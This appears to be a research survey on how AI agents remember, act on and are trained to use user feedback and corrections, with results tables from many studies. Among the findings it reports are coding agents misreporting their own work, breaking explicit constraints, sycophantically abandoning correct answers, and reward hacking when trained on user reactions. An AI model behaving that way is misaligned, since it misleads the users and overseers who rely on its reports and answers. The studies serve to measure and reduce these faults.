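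According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT's score for following preferences in OpenAI's tests rose from 31.4% with the 2024 memory system to 71.3% with the new one. Its score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% to 82.8%. The gap between the two new scores suggests that ChatGPT, like the systems Feng and colleagues tested, still recalls things more reliably than it acts on them, although the two tests may not be equally hard. The preferences in OpenAI's examples include not mentioning a certain person again, but the scores don't measure how well ChatGPT learns from criticism of its work.

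Anthropic offers a similar process for agents that businesses build on Claude. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scheduled review of past sessions to find recurring mistakes and preferences shared across a team. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, but gives neither the starting rate nor a comparison with extra attempts. Harvey's agents remembered details such as workarounds for certain file types, which they could have learned without user feedback.

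Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports a 97% fall in first-pass errors at the online retailer Rakuten, but without a control for comparison. Its example of agents remembering human corrections, from Netflix, has no figures.

### Lessons applied too widely

An agent that remembers feedback can also apply it where it doesn't belong. In an example from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a user likes a decluttering method called Sentimental Archiving, and the agent saves this preference to the user's profile. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. The agent still tells the client to catalogue every item that way.

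Most tests would miss this mistake. Xu et al. observe in their June 2026 survey, *Always-On Agents*, that preference benchmarks treat following a preference more strongly as better, and that none rewarded an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference it once held. An agent that put a bike shed on every diagram could do well on such a benchmark. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's test does include scenarios about where a correction stops applying.

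Deleting an outdated preference may not be enough, because the agent could pick it up again from old conversations. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that keeps the preference but marks it as withdrawn. In one of its cases, the agent had to choose among several answers, three of which relied on the same withdrawn preference but worded it differently. The record helped the agent recognise all three and choose a different answer.

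## What real users' feedback looks like, and what models do when it is wrong

Unlike the simulated users described so far, real users have work to finish and no list of criteria to base their feedback on. Session logs record what they tell agents, but researchers disagree widely on what counts as a correction.

### Corrections in agent sessions

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 16,000 agent sessions before building a simulated user. Half the sessions came from an internally deployed assistant, a quarter from a public set of computer-use records, and a quarter from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. About three quarters of the sessions had more than one user message. Users explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of these multi-turn sessions, and 36.0% of the corrections came straight after the agent had used a tool.

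The researchers detected corrections by searching every message after the first for expressions such as "wrong", "doesn't work", "you missed", "error" and "fix", and their Chinese equivalents. They then used more keywords to sort the corrections by kind. One message could count under several kinds:

| Kind of error | Messages | Some of the words that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | about 7,000 | "forgot", "as I said", "again" |
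| Wrong approach | about 2,100 | "not this way", "instead" |
| Wrong format | about 1,900 | "json", "table" |
| Ignored instruction | 714 | "didn't follow", "I asked" |
| Made-up content | 316 | "made up", "source?" |

This method is crude. It counts "Now fix the login page" as a correction, although that is a new request. "Try again" counts as both a correction and a complaint about lost context, because it contains "again", so the choice of keywords may explain why that category is the most common. The search also flagged 2.0% of the sessions with a single user message, which have no later message to search. The 36.0% is hard to interpret without knowing how often user messages of any kind follow a tool step.

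In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read 20,574 whole sessions and look for problems the developer had objected to. A second pass removed nearly half of the reported problems because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

In this study, lost context caused only 4.3% of the problems, while 36.5% came from the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. The labels for causes are not very reliable, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only 72% of the time. The two findings may also describe some of the same events. A developer whose rule the agent has broken can't tell whether the agent lost the rule or disregarded it, and may well write "as I said" in either case.

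The most common problem, at 38%, was that the agent broke an explicit constraint. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column and got a full migration workflow. In 23% of cases, the agent misreported its own work, sometimes by claiming to have met the developer's condition when the log showed otherwise. A developer who believes such a report has no reason to repeat the correction.

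*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate. Its September release covers almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46% of prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. But this definition of pushback includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which don't imply that the agent made a mistake. A small model labeled the messages, and its labels matched people's on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

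Tang and colleagues found only about five problems per 100 user turns in terminal sessions, even though 5,785 of those sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The gap is partly because one problem can draw several objections and their method deliberately left out doubtful cases. Estimates of how often users correct agents can therefore differ even for much the same sessions. PersonaForge also draws on SWE-chat, so the three studies aren't independent.

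### Repeated corrections

None of these studies measures how often users had to repeat a correction, though it does happen. In one SWE-chat session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter despite the user's corrections. In another, the user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them to stop.

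They also found that the next session on the same project had a problem 52% of the time after a session with at least one problem, compared with 34% after a session without any. Each form of problem also tended to recur from one session to the next. This would happen if agents failed to learn from corrections, but also if some projects are harder than others or some developers complain more.

The closest thing to a count comes from Zhou and colleagues, who developed TellOnce. They collected 142 conflicts from 32 transcripts of one user's work, or more than four per transcript, though each transcript was roughly a million tokens long.

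Agents may be improving. Tang and colleagues found that the number of problems per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, although broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. In SWE-chat, users pushed back at about the same rate from January to September 2026. People may give better agents harder work, which would hide an improvement. *SWE-Together* (2026) avoids this problem by turning real sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, so every agent faces the same work. Agents that performed better on these tasks needed fewer corrections.

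### What the logs leave out

Logs have no control group, so they don't show what an agent would have produced if the user hadn't corrected it. Comparing sessions with and without corrections doesn't solve this, because people correct more when the work is going badly.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a control experiment on 1,000 exchanges from each of two collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, in which the user had expressed dissatisfaction with an answer. GPT-4o mini wrote two new answers to each request, one based on the original request alone and the other based on the request, the rejected answer and the user's complaint. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them, compared the two.

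On LMSYS, answers written with the user's complaint beat fresh attempts only 48% of the time, even though the reward model took the complaint into account. Results on WildChat were similar. Real users' feedback therefore helped no more than trying again without it, whereas comments written from a grading rubric doubled the repair rate in Yen and colleagues' experiments.

Real feedback may contain less information than a rubric, but the test's set-up could also explain the result. The rejected answers mostly came from much weaker models, so GPT-4o mini may have fixed many of the problems just by being a better model. Having a poor answer in the prompt may also have made the revision worse. The test would be worth repeating with a current model revising its own work.

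Logs also miss dissatisfaction that users don't express. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the 2024 responses with ones from three newer models, there were far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still of this kind.

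Users who give up may leave no record. The tool behind SWE-chat saves a session when the developer commits code, so the dataset omits sessions whose output the developer abandons entirely. Baumann and colleagues report a mean success score of 73 out of 100, as rated by a language model. They calculate that the mean would be 59 if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

Even in recorded sessions, the outcome is often unclear. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution for only 9% of the problems. The agent fixed 91% of these after the developer objected and 3% on its own. These figures don't mean that objections usually work, because when no resolution was visible, the developer may have fixed the code by hand, accepted it as it was, or lost patience.

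### Why people give little useful feedback

Interviews can reach some of the people the logs miss. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. When an answer was poor, many just repeated or reworded the request. Others started a new chat, switched to another model, or finished the job themselves. Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

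The researchers describe four barriers, each involving a failure by both the model and the user. In the first, common ground, the model drifts away from the goal, and the user abandons the conversation instead of steering it back. Ten of the 16 participants mentioned lost context of this kind. In the second, verifiability, the model makes things up, and the user, short of time, doesn't check whether it has acted on the feedback. In the third, communication, the model doesn't ask what an unclear comment means, and the user can't find the words for what is wrong. In the fourth, informativeness, the model changes too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again", which doesn't tell the model what to change.

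To lower these barriers, they built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface running on GPT-4o. Users could attach comments to highlighted passages, undo changes, compare versions side by side, and open a panel in which the model asked questions to clarify their feedback. Twenty people each did two writing tasks, one with FeedbackGPT and one with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each:

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
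|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback messages that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a feedback message, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Participants' rating of the finished text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Participants' rating of their productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

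The differences in goal, detail and length were statistically significant, but the difference in clarity was not. Some of the extra length may come from the software, which added the highlighted passage to the message along with each comment.

The interface helped people write more specific feedback, but there is no sign that the model did better work with that feedback. Participants rated the finished texts almost the same, and the study reports no independent assessment of them. Nine of the 20 participants also felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

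### When the user is wrong

One interviewee complained of the opposite problem: "Sometimes the AI agrees even when I'm wrong". Researchers call this sycophancy. *Are You Sure?* (Laban and colleagues, 2023) made an early measurement of it, called the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a classification question, then answered again after a simulated user challenged it without giving a reason, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" Across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%, on average. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

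FlipFlop's design matters more now than its numbers, because the user challenged every answer, right or wrong. In most experiments with accurate feedback, the software stops at the first right answer, so the model never receives an unjustified objection. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and switches its answer whenever the user objects. It ends with a score of 100% if the user objects only to wrong answers, but 20% if the user objects to every answer.

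Real users presumably fall somewhere in between. The formula for self-correction then applies, with the user's judgement in place of the model's. If the user catches half of the wrong answers and objects to no right ones, this model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If the user also objects to one in eight of the right answers, accuracy stays at 80%.

A high incorporation rate is good only if the requests were sound. Refusing a correction isn't always a fault, either. In *Feedback Friction*, Llama 4 Scout kept its answer about the Green Revolution when the answer key was probably wrong. To tell good judgement from obedience or stubbornness, a test has to include both justified and unjustified objections and score the responses to each separately.

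Lv and colleagues partly address this in their own benchmark, where the simulated user gives information containing contradictions for the model to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.2% on it, but that score averages efficiency, tool use, task completion and response quality, so it doesn't show how often the model noticed a contradiction.

The log studies also don't measure how often real users are wrong. That surely depends on the kind of remark. A user can't be mistaken about wanting a bike shed on the diagram, but can be mistaken about whether a load calculation is correct. In the second case, the agent could check the calculation or ask the user for a reason before changing anything. Agents seldom ask. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

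When an agent with a memory gives way to a mistaken user, later conversations can also be affected. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* tested what happens when the user takes a claim back, using MiniMax-M3 in two agent systems. After the user spent two turns retracting the claim in conversation, the failure rate on later requests in the same field fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% in one system and from 37.9% to 35.1% in the other. Having the agent edit its stored notes worked better, so a user who has misled an agent should probably ask it to correct its notes as well.

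## Training models to revise when told they are wrong

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on single answers. The model answers each question once and earns a reward if a verifier accepts the answer, so it gets no practice at answering again after a rejection. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on maths problems, then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it failed to solve in five turns, the model gave the same answer all five times.

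This suggests that models fail to use feedback partly because of how they were trained. If so, training them differently should reduce the failures, and the changes that work may show what was wrong with the original training.

### Why single-answer training leads to repetition

Liu and colleagues also compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, and the share of distinct answers fell in every comparison. It fell from 38.0% to 15.4% for one model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 57.6% to 51.7% for another with 7 billion.

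Their explanation is that training concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that two independent answers match is

$$\text{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)^2 \ge e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, which is low when the model nearly always gives the same answer. As entropy falls, repetition becomes unavoidable for a model that doesn't learn from the conversation.

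A repeated answer is weak evidence that a model read the feedback and rejected it, because the model might have repeated the answer anyway. If its answers did not depend on the conversation and it gave the same answer 93% of the time, it would give that answer five times in a row in about 70% of cases, just as it would in five fresh attempts.

### Rewarding a later success

Liu and colleagues changed the training so that the model could earn a reward after a failure. The prompt contains the question, the model's earlier wrong answers and a message such as "Try again" after each. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or runs out of turns. They call this method Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO) because the model receives only one kind of feedback.

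A plain reward for any correct answer would allow careless guessing, so they made two adjustments. If the model succeeds on turn $t$ of a conversation with $T$ turns and $E$ different answers, its reward is

$$R = \gamma^t - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a correct first answer scores 0.5, a correct second answer 0.25 and a correct fifth answer about 0.03. The other term penalises repetition, weighted by $\lambda$. If the model never succeeds, it gets only the penalty, which is $0.8\lambda$ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones.

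The table shows how often a model with 3 billion parameters found the right answer within five tries. Both kinds of training used maths problems:

| Test | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained with "try again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems like those in training | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| TheoremQA (university-level theorems) | 28.3% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| HotpotQA | 7.8% | 19.5% | 26.6% |
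| GPQA | 51.6% | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| MMLU | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |

On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, training on single answers made the model worse, and the new training more than reversed the loss. However, MMLU and GPQA questions normally have four options, so a model that rules out each rejected option needs at most four of its five tries. Even guessing at random on every try would solve 76% of questions, and none of the five models in the study reached that level on GPQA. Unless the researchers removed the options, the trained models were still poor at ruling out answers they had been told were wrong.

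Liu and colleagues describe their baseline as five independent answers from the model trained on single answers. That controls for the number of tries, but a model that nearly always gives the same answer gains little from resampling, so some of the improvement may come from more varied answers. The feedback message did help, since models trained and tested with it did over 8% better at their peak than models with a blank message, though its exact wording made little difference.

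Training with up to ten turns worked no better than training with up to five. Models trained either way beat the model trained on single answers at every turn limit the researchers tested, from one to ten. The largest model in these experiments had only 7 billion parameters, and much larger models may respond differently.

*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) uses a similar method with a different reward. Its 1.5-billion-parameter maths model is told how many attempts it has left, between one and five. A correct answer earns the same reward on any attempt, so the model is free to explore early on. A second attempt raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, but raised that of the same model trained on single answers only from 42.3% to 43.2%.

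The multi-attempt model fixed about one in eight of its mistakes on the second attempt, while the other model fixed fewer than one in 60. With four attempts, the multi-attempt model reached 53.8%, so the third and fourth attempts added little. The researchers didn't compare these figures with independent attempts.

Their example dialogue shows how a model can reach the right answer without finding its mistake. The problem asks for the number $c$ such that $x(3x+1) < c$ exactly when $x$ lies between $-7/3$ and 2. The expression equals 14 at both ends of the interval, but the model calculates 140/3 at one of them. It answers 140/3, is told that this is wrong, and switches to 14, the remaining candidate. The second attempt, as printed, doesn't correct the arithmetic.

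The multi-attempt model's small lead on the first attempt is less convincing. That lead came from AIME, where the model solved two more of the 30 problems, and from another small competition set. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the multi-attempt model did slightly worse than the model trained on single answers.

### Contextual inertia

Some failures to revise have causes other than a narrow range of answers. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues studied problems that a model usually solves when it gets all the information in one message but fails to solve when the information arrives over several turns. They call the cause contextual inertia, a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after new information has made that reasoning wrong.

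GPT-4o rated how closely a model's final answer followed the logic of its previous one, as a measure of inertia. The similarity was usually strong, and it was about as strong when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. The models seemed to copy their earlier reasoning whether or not it was good.

Clearing the conversation and restating the request, as Laban and colleagues recommend to users, should help if the problem is inertia. It won't help if the model has a narrow range of answers, because the model will probably produce the same answer again.

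Chen and colleagues tried to train the inertia away. They collected conversations in which a model did worse than it would have with the full request in one message. They then rewarded it for a correct final answer and added a smaller reward, the single-turn anchor. If $m$ is the model's final answer, with tokens $m_1, m_2, \ldots$, and $i^{\text{full}}$ is the complete, correct request, the anchor reward is

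$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/|m|}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The reward is high if that model would be likely to write the same answer after reading only the complete request, without a conversation that could mislead it.

The researchers tested the result on maths problems in which the user corrected wrong details and on others in which the user added missing ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only the correct final answer:

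| Model | Details corrected: before, ordinary, with anchor | Details added: before, ordinary, with anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.3%, 73.4%, 74.5% | 49.3%, 63.6%, 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9%, 83.6%, 82.2% | 63.8%, 80.3%, 85.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.4%, 88.2%, 89.8% | 77.2%, 83.9%, 90.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5%, 62.0%, 64.0% | 47.0%, 60.8%, 64.9% |

The anchor clearly helped when the user added details. When the user made a correction, it added no more than two points, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better without it. Most of the gain on corrections came from rewarding right answers at the end of a conversation. Supervised training on correct answers lowered the correction scores of three of the four models.

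After training with the anchor, the models still followed their earlier reasoning closely in conversations that had gone well, but less closely in those that had gone badly. This is better than a general habit of changing the answer. Scores also rose as the harmful copying fell, which supports inertia as a cause.

### Learning from a teacher's comments

Telling a model to "try again" gives it no information about what went wrong. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models on more detailed feedback. Their method, RL2F, turns an ordinary problem with a known answer into a lesson that a teacher model gives a student model.

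The student attempts the problem, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is right, the student gets a reward of 1 and the dialogue ends. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the attempt alongside the reference solution or hidden test results, then writes a comment that should point out the mistake without revealing the answer. The student reads the comment and tries again. If it runs out of turns, its reward is 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student's weights to make successful dialogues more likely.

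The teacher can be the same model as the student, because the teacher's advantage is access to the solution. The researchers checked whether comments leaked the answer by searching for it in the text and by having another model read them. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases, although a comment can give away much of the reasoning without stating the answer.

The researchers first trained Gemma 3 12B, a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, on competition maths. On the first turn, RL2F did about as well as training on single answers. Its lead grew with each further turn of teaching, which suggests that the training improved the model's use of the teacher's comments more than its mathematical ability. The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model. With a teacher, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of difficult applied maths problems.

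The training used only maths, but some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. The researchers ran 13 further tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, nine of which appear here:

| Task | Teacher present | Before | Trained on single answers | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | Yes | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | Yes | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
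| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | No | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Maze navigation | No | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Circuit decoding | No | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Finding out a user's preferences | No | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Film recommendations | No | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Code editing | No | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The average gain was about seven points on the three tasks with a teacher and nearly five on the ten without one. Both averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Linguini accounts for two thirds of the gain with a teacher. Without a teacher, the gains on word grouping, mazes and circuits were large, but the other seven tasks improved by only about one point on average. Of the two tasks closest to serving a user, finding out preferences improved by about three points and recommending films by almost nothing.

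Klissarov and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater "in-context plasticity", meaning that the model changes its answer more readily when given new information in the conversation. In one of their examples, a model has to describe how the solution of a differential equation behaves when $x-t$ is large. The untrained model answers $-1/(x-t)$ and repeats this twice despite the teacher's comments. The trained model starts with the same answer, tries another, and then reaches the accepted one, $1 + 1/\sqrt{x-t}$.

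This example is not entirely clear, partly because the two models received different comments. The untrained model's answer also satisfies the equation to leading order, as the calculation in the teacher's second comment shows, and the part of the problem printed in the paper doesn't show what rules that answer out. Keeping the answer may therefore have been reasonable, as it probably was for Llama 4 Scout on the Green Revolution question.

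Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training encourages sycophancy, but leave the question to later studies. There is good reason to think it might, because in RL2F, UFO and multi-attempt training the model receives an objection only after a wrong answer. It could therefore learn that an objection always means a mistake, and nothing in the training would penalise it for abandoning a right answer. This would be easy to change, because the verifier already checks which answers are right. The software could sometimes object to a correct answer and reward the model for keeping it.

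In a further experiment, the researchers trained the student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. The trained model could then comment on its own attempts and revise them. It did better this way than with a teacher that had the answer, which is surprising because self-correction had helped models little in earlier studies. However, the main experiments counted a problem as solved once any attempt succeeded. If this experiment did too, later revisions couldn't lower the score, and the result wouldn't show that the model could stop at the right time.

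### Feedback absorbed into the weights

A model can also learn from comments during training so that it no longer needs them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A much larger model comments on a small model's answers during training, and the small model is then tested on its first answer, without any comments.

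Ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns mostly taught the model to use the comment when it had one. The first answer hardly improved, even though the model practised both answers. Song and colleagues therefore developed two methods aimed at improving the first answer.

In self-distillation, the model answers, reads a comment and revises. The training then makes the revised answer more likely in response to the original question alone, as if the model had thought of it unaided. The model answers the same question several times, and the weight of revised answer $i$ in training depends on

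$$A_i = r'_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r'_i$ is the reward for that revised answer and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the first answers. Suppose that two of eight first answers are right and that all eight are right after revision. Each revised answer then gets a weight of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The more usual method would subtract the average reward of the revised answers, which is 1, and the model would learn nothing from eight successful corrections.

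In the other method, feedback modelling, the model learns to predict the comment alongside its usual training. A comment contains more information about a failed answer than a score of 0, so the model can learn even from problems it never solves.

This table shows accuracy on the first answer, without feedback:

| Task | Before | Single answers | Two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
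|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Two-turn training generally doesn't improve first answers, but Binary Matrix is a clear exception. Both new methods improved results most on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, and much less on MATH-500. They also raised creative writing scores.

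Liu and colleagues found that practice over several turns also improved first answers, so the studies partly disagree. More detailed comments don't explain the difference, because two-turn training had about the same effect on first answers to Knights and Knaves when Song and colleagues told the model only whether its answer was right.

Training on feedback can teach a model lessons that apply to many problems, such as how to check a logic puzzle, and every user then benefits. The model still needs to be able to use comments it has just read in a conversation, because training can't teach it in advance that a particular user wants a bike shed on a diagram.

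### The user's next message as evidence

In the training methods described so far, the model mostly answers questions. A customer-service agent may exchange many messages and use many tools before a program can check whether it has done the job. If the only reward comes at the end, a useful question, a mistake and its later repair all receive the same reward.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the customer's reactions to tell these apart. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, divides each conversation into segments. A segment contains everything the agent says and does between two user messages. The next user message serves as evidence about the segment just before it, with a score of 1, 0 or −1:

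| What the user does next | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms, ends the conversation, or gives information the agent asked for | 1 |
| Replies vaguely, or the reply is invalid | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges a solution, or changes their mind | −1 |

During training, the agent tries each task several times. For segment $q$ of conversation $k$, the method compares the reaction $f_{k,q}$ with reactions at the same point in the other conversations:

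$$A^p_{k,q} = \frac{f_{k,q} - \mu_f}{\sigma_f + \epsilon}, \qquad A_{k,q} = A^o_k + \lambda A^p_{k,q}.$$

Here $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of those reactions, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $A^o_k$ is the ordinary credit for the final result, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose that after their second exchange, three of four users confirm and one objects. The three segments before the confirmations each gain about 0.29 in credit, and the one before the objection loses about 0.87. If all four users react the same way, the adjustment is zero.

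The researchers compared this with the same training using only the final result, running each version three times. Across nine sets of customer-service tasks, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion.

Almost all of the larger model's gain came from two sets of telecom tasks, where its scores rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. On the other seven sets, it gained an average of 0.4 points. The smaller model's gain was spread more evenly, but telecom tasks still accounted for nearly two thirds of it.

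Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In the telecom tasks, the customer has to change settings on their own phone and report what happens, so the next message often shows whether the agent's last instruction worked. An airline customer can't see whether the agent has applied a fare rule correctly. The reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks, so it included neither telecom set.

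The paper's other evidence suggests that the model learned a more specific skill, which is to stop repeating an action that fails. On one of the telecom sets, the larger model trained with user reactions solved 73 tasks that the other agent did not. The other agent failed 68 of these because it used up its allowance of errors. In the paper's detailed example, that agent repeatedly tried to operate the customer's phone, which only the customer could do. The agent trained with reactions made the same mistake twice and then handed control back to the customer.

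The content and timing of the reactions both mattered. In single runs with the smaller model, the average was 39.4% with the correct reactions and 34.7% with none. It fell to 33.9% when the researchers attached each reaction to the wrong segment, 32.7% when they randomized the scores, and 15.1% when they reversed them.

This shows that user messages can contain a useful training signal, but the users were simulated. For each message, the simulator produced a private label, such as "confirm" or "challenge", and the method used the label instead of the message. Real users provide no labels, and studies of real sessions differ widely in which messages they count as corrections. A user's change of mind also counts against the agent here, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong.

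An agent trained this way may also learn to please the user instead of doing the task well, because a bad plan still scores 1 if the user confirms it. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight of users' reactions for this reason. They cite earlier work in which training on real users' reactions led to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

### Training the reflection itself

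Reflexion relies on whatever notes the model happens to write. Several groups have trained models to write better ones, usually for another attempt at the same task. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) instead trains a model to write advice for new tasks. An actor does the tasks, and a reflector reads the records of three or five attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then tries each task in a new batch once. Training changes only the reflector's weights, so any improvement from training must come from the instructions.

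During training, the software scores a set of instructions by having the actor repeat the tasks that the reflector has just read about. This could encourage advice that fits only those tasks, so the prompt includes an instruction to write for future ones. The test uses kinds of task absent from training. For example, no training task required cooling anything, yet the trained reflector inferred from failed attempts that the actor should look for the fridge.

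The researchers tested this in ALFWorld and in MiniHack, a collection of small grid-based games. The actor and reflector both started as Qwen2.5 7B. Each run produced ten sets of instructions, and these are the average success rates for the best one:

| Kind of task | Initial instructions | Three attempts read: untrained, trained | Five attempts read: untrained, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, cool an object | 13.3% | 42.4%, 49.2% | 38.8%, 48.0% |
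| ALFWorld, place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6%, 42.5% | 28.3%, 41.2% |
| MiniHack, read an item | 29.1% | 34.7%, 38.4% | 32.2%, 40.0% |
| MiniHack, zap an item | 10.4% | 18.8%, 14.1% | 23.1%, 27.8% |

The trained reflector did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, including those for two MiniHack tasks not shown. The untrained reflector also improved on the initial instructions, so the model could already draw some general lessons. These results suggest that poor reflections may be why ExpeL's rules got worse when the rule-writing model also saw reflections.

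The success rates are probably too high, though, because the researchers used the same fixed group of tasks to pick the best of ten sets of instructions and to report its score. Both reflectors were scored this way, so the bias affects the comparison between them less than the gain over the initial instructions.

Shalev and colleagues also report that the instructions kept improving after the fourth rewrite, the last one covered in training. Their evidence is that between 32.5% and 55% of the best instructions came from later rewrites. But six of the ten rewrites came after the fourth, so about 60% of the best instructions would come from them even if every rewrite were equally good. In one ALFWorld setting, a quarter of the best instructions came from the tenth and last rewrite, which is a stronger hint of continued improvement.

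How well the skill carried over to a different environment depended on the size of the training batches. A reflector trained on MiniHack in batches of five attempts beat the untrained one on four of six kinds of ALFWorld task, but one trained in batches of three did worse on all six. The researchers suspect that the smaller batches too often contained no successful attempt to learn from.

*Agent-Reflex* describes a way to train the acting model itself to recover from mistakes, with no separate reflector. Nine models attempt tasks in simulated services where some tools return errors. An analysing model compares successes with failures on the same task and writes recovery rules. The training data then come from three kinds of recovery:

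| Where the agent resumes | What helps it recover | What the training example keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Just before its first mistake | A recovery rule in the prompt | The history, without the rule |
| At the start of the task | A recovery rule in the prompt | The task, without the rule |
| After its mistake | A simulated user's correction, based on the rule | The history and the correction |

Only recoveries that complete the task become training examples. Removing the rule means the agent has to learn to recover without this hint. The user's correction stays because an agent would see such a message in real use. A final stage of reinforcement learning gives the agent more practice with faulty tools.

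The trained model performed much better than the original Qwen3-8B when tasks included disturbances. On customer-service tasks with altered user messages, it succeeded 53.4% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the original. On the longer VitaBench tasks, it succeeded 15.2% of the time, compared with 5.5%. But these tests don't isolate the response to a correction, and the trained model also did better on customer-service tasks without disturbances.

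The researchers tested which training data mattered by leaving out one kind of recovery at a time and averaging the scores under faulty tools and altered user messages. Without the user corrections, the score fell from 45.9% to 43.0% on customer service and from 12.3% to 10.9% on VitaBench. Leaving out the recoveries that began just before a mistake lowered the scores more, to 41.3% and 8.9%. Practice at noticing its own mistakes therefore helped the agent more than practice at following a user's corrections, at least on tests where users weren't mainly there to correct it.
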